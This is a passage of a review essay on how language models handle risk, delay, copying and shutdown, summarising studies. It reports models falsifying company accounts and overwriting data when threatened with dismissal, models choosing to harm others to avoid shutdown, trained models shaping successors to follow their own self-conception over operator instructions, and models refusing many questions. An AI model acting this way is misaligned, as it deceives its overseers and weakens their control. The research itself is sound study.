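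Most models also became more cautious when the tokens had a stated consequence. In some versions, the final total would decide how many extra processors the model received or how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpfulness. The 42 usable comparisons also covered choices for people and other AIs. Twenty showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. Larger sums also made the leading models more cautious. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the average payoff to avoid a gamble worth $10 on average, and about 15% to avoid one worth $10 million.

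Refusing a gamble doesn't always show risk aversion. In one scenario, Opus 5 could either be certain of making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but in the answer printed in the paper, Opus 5 took the 14 and explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that explanation is accurate, the model had little to gain from the gamble, though models' explanations are often unreliable, according to the paper. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so many of the questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

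*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found more risk aversion. Twelve models chose between investments with different average returns and amounts of risk, and all were risk-averse, to degrees that differed by company. They had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they could not reason first. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning before answering moves models towards the option with the best average outcome. Investment also seems to be a special case. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk-neutral in most of Mikaelson's scenarios but strongly cautious about a pension fund.

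Instances of one model may also vary less than people do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared 100 instances of Llama-3.3-70B with 764 people in a game about searching for food near predators. The instances stayed in safer places than people did, and their estimated attitudes to risk were about half as spread out. Earlier calculations suggested that a family of copies can grow faster if some members take risks and others play safe, so copies of a model like this one might need instructions to vary enough.

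### Threats of shutdown

In some experiments, the scenario puts the model's survival at stake. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, asked four models to prepare a company's annual accounts and told them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. The company made a profit for two years and then lost money for three. Every model reported the profits correctly. In the final year, three of the models each reported a false profit in four of five runs, and the fourth did so in two. Several also overwrote the original data.

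Lu and colleagues call this behaviour risky because it harms others, not because it shows a preference for gambles. It could still follow from the logic that Jarne Ornia and colleagues described, in which an agent close to running out of resources has little left to lose. A model facing dismissal for an honest report risks little more by lying. But the comparison between good and bad years doesn't establish that motive, because a model might also falsify losses to please the company.

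A larger test used 1,000 situations in which a model could either accept shutdown or harm others to avoid it. Each model wrote a public line of thought and a supposedly hidden one, and made a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.1 chose harm in 1.5% and 2.9%, though it refused to answer about a third of the questions. Asking for a hidden thought may suggest that it should differ from the public one, so GPT-5-Chat's results could partly measure its ability to write a villainous character. The difference between the two models is harder to explain by the wording of the request, because both received the same one.

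### Training models to avoid risk

Buchanan and Foster provide the most direct evidence that makers can choose these preferences. They selected several levels of risk aversion and trained an open model to have each one. The model's choices between investments then closely matched the levels they had selected.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, had a safety purpose. They build on a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill to make AI agents averse to risking resources. A misaligned agent of this kind might accept modest, reliable pay for cooperating with people, where a risk-neutral one would try for a small chance of taking far more. The target was a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion:

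u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Here x is an amount in dollars. An agent with this function values a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing at about $38. Each extra dollar adds so much less utility than the last that the agent prefers a certain $100 to a 60% chance of any larger sum. It still accepts some gambles, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

The researchers wrote descriptions of such an agent and trained four models to behave as though the description were always in their prompt. The training questions were open-ended, without the numbered menus of gambles used in the main test. The models still became more risk-averse on that test, and the effect was much larger in the two from Google's Gemma family than in the two from Alibaba's Qwen family. In all four models, statements about character, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than rules for particular situations.

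The training also made all four models favour short-term rewards more on a separate questionnaire, though nobody had intended this. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted under the target function. A maker who wants a careful agent might therefore get one that is impatient, or one that turns down worthwhile gambles.

### Has anyone varied copying, backup or resets?

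No study appears to have varied copying, backup or resets while measuring a model's patience or willingness to take risks. Hao and Ho varied what models thought of copies but didn't offer them gambles or delayed rewards. Mikaelson and colleagues measured attitudes to risk in detail but never told a model that it had a backup. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reset the model's memory before every trial so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. It had no trials without a reset for comparison, so it can't show whether resets affect risk-taking.

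*The Memory Trap* (2026) finds that memories of harmless work can make agents act without enough care on a different task. In the experiment, an agent completes a harmless task, then starts a new session with or without a record of it. The researchers measure whether it then takes an irreversible action without asking the user or checking first. The finding suggests that a reset could sometimes make a model more careful by removing a bad habit. But an agent that skips a check may not have noticed the danger, so the experiment doesn't show how much risk it would knowingly accept.

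Dhoot and colleagues mention that copying could affect risk-taking even without backups. Suppose a thousand copies face separate coin tosses, and each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. A copy that cares about the total winnings is then in effect choosing for all of them, so it might gamble despite being risk-averse, much as copies that pool their winnings would. The researchers cite a philosophical argument for this by Hayden Wilkinson but did not test the idea.

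Researchers could combine the existing methods in a direct test. They could offer the versions that Hao and Ho trained a gamble in which losing means deletion, and record the smallest guaranteed payment each version would take instead. They would then repeat the test after telling the model that a recent backup exists. If the case for backups is right, the weights version should now take more risk, and the running-process version about as much as before. To test patience, they could tell a model that it will be reset at midnight and ask whether it would use a computing budget before or after the reset.

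### Imitation, training or a response to circumstances

Imitation of human writing explains some of these results well, since humans also discount hyperbolically and become more cautious as the stakes rise. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel fear, it stopped gambling almost entirely. In the paper's example, a model reasons that it should avoid gambles because the user wants it to show fear, which is closer to acting a part than to being afraid. But imitation does not explain other results as well. People usually dislike losses more than they like equal gains, but Qwen3-4B showed little sign of this. It also asked less to sell an object than it would pay to buy it, the reverse of what people usually do. Larger models moved towards risk neutrality, which they should not have done if they simply imitated people better, since most people are risk-averse.

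Models may also be responding to their own circumstances. A model pauses between messages, so it wouldn't experience a month's delay as waiting, and if it took this into account, we would expect low discount rates. An unknown risk of ceasing to exist could also explain the hyperbolic curve. On that reading, the rates in Rios-Sialer's study correspond to an average risk of 0.2% to 0.4% a day, which isn't absurd for software that companies replace every year or two. But the same calculation gives the human volunteers a 1.3% chance of dying each day, so the questionnaire must be measuring something besides survival.

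Hao and Ho's untrained models are stronger evidence against this explanation, because being easy to copy had not by itself taught them to treat a copy's survival as their own. Anyone can copy these models, and their training data very likely included text about copying, yet they almost never identified an identical deployment as themselves. They were also no more willing to be replaced by a copy than by a stranger.

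The shutdown experiments show that models respond to circumstances described in a prompt. But a model trained on many stories about machines fighting for survival might give the same answers without any concern for itself. Lu and colleagues changed how often a model chose to harm others by adjusting an internal signal associated with self-preservation. The response to a threat therefore depends on traits that training can alter.

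Differences in training account for the widest range of results. The five versions of each of Hao and Ho's models had the same original weights and faced the same proposals, but their average acceptance of an identical replacement ranged from 11% to 95%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 are about equally easy to copy and reset, but they treat risk differently. The evidence therefore favours the view that a digital mind's patience and attitude to risk will depend more on its makers than on how easily it can be copied. Ease of copying still matters under this view because it determines what a mind could lose. But training can determine whether the mind regards a copy as itself, and so whether a backup gives it any reason to take risks.

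Makers won't always choose these preferences deliberately. Companies train models mainly to be useful and safe, and customers then favour some models over others, so attitudes to risk may be a by-product. Users who download a model can also retrain it.

Models may also pass on their preferences. When Hao and Ho asked the models they had trained to prepare training material for a successor, the models devoted half of it to their own self-conception in 67% to 88% of answers. Untrained models put the successor under the operator's instructions 96% of the time. Trained models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time, and about as often trained the successor to see itself as their continuation. A maker's early choice or mistake could therefore last for several generations of models.

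Makers would probably have less control over emulations than over language models. Short training on what "I" means changed language models' stated choices about being replaced. But an emulation might keep fearing death whatever it came to believe about copies, just as the Buddhist monastics feared death despite denying a lasting self. Its makers might have to rely on choosing whom to scan.
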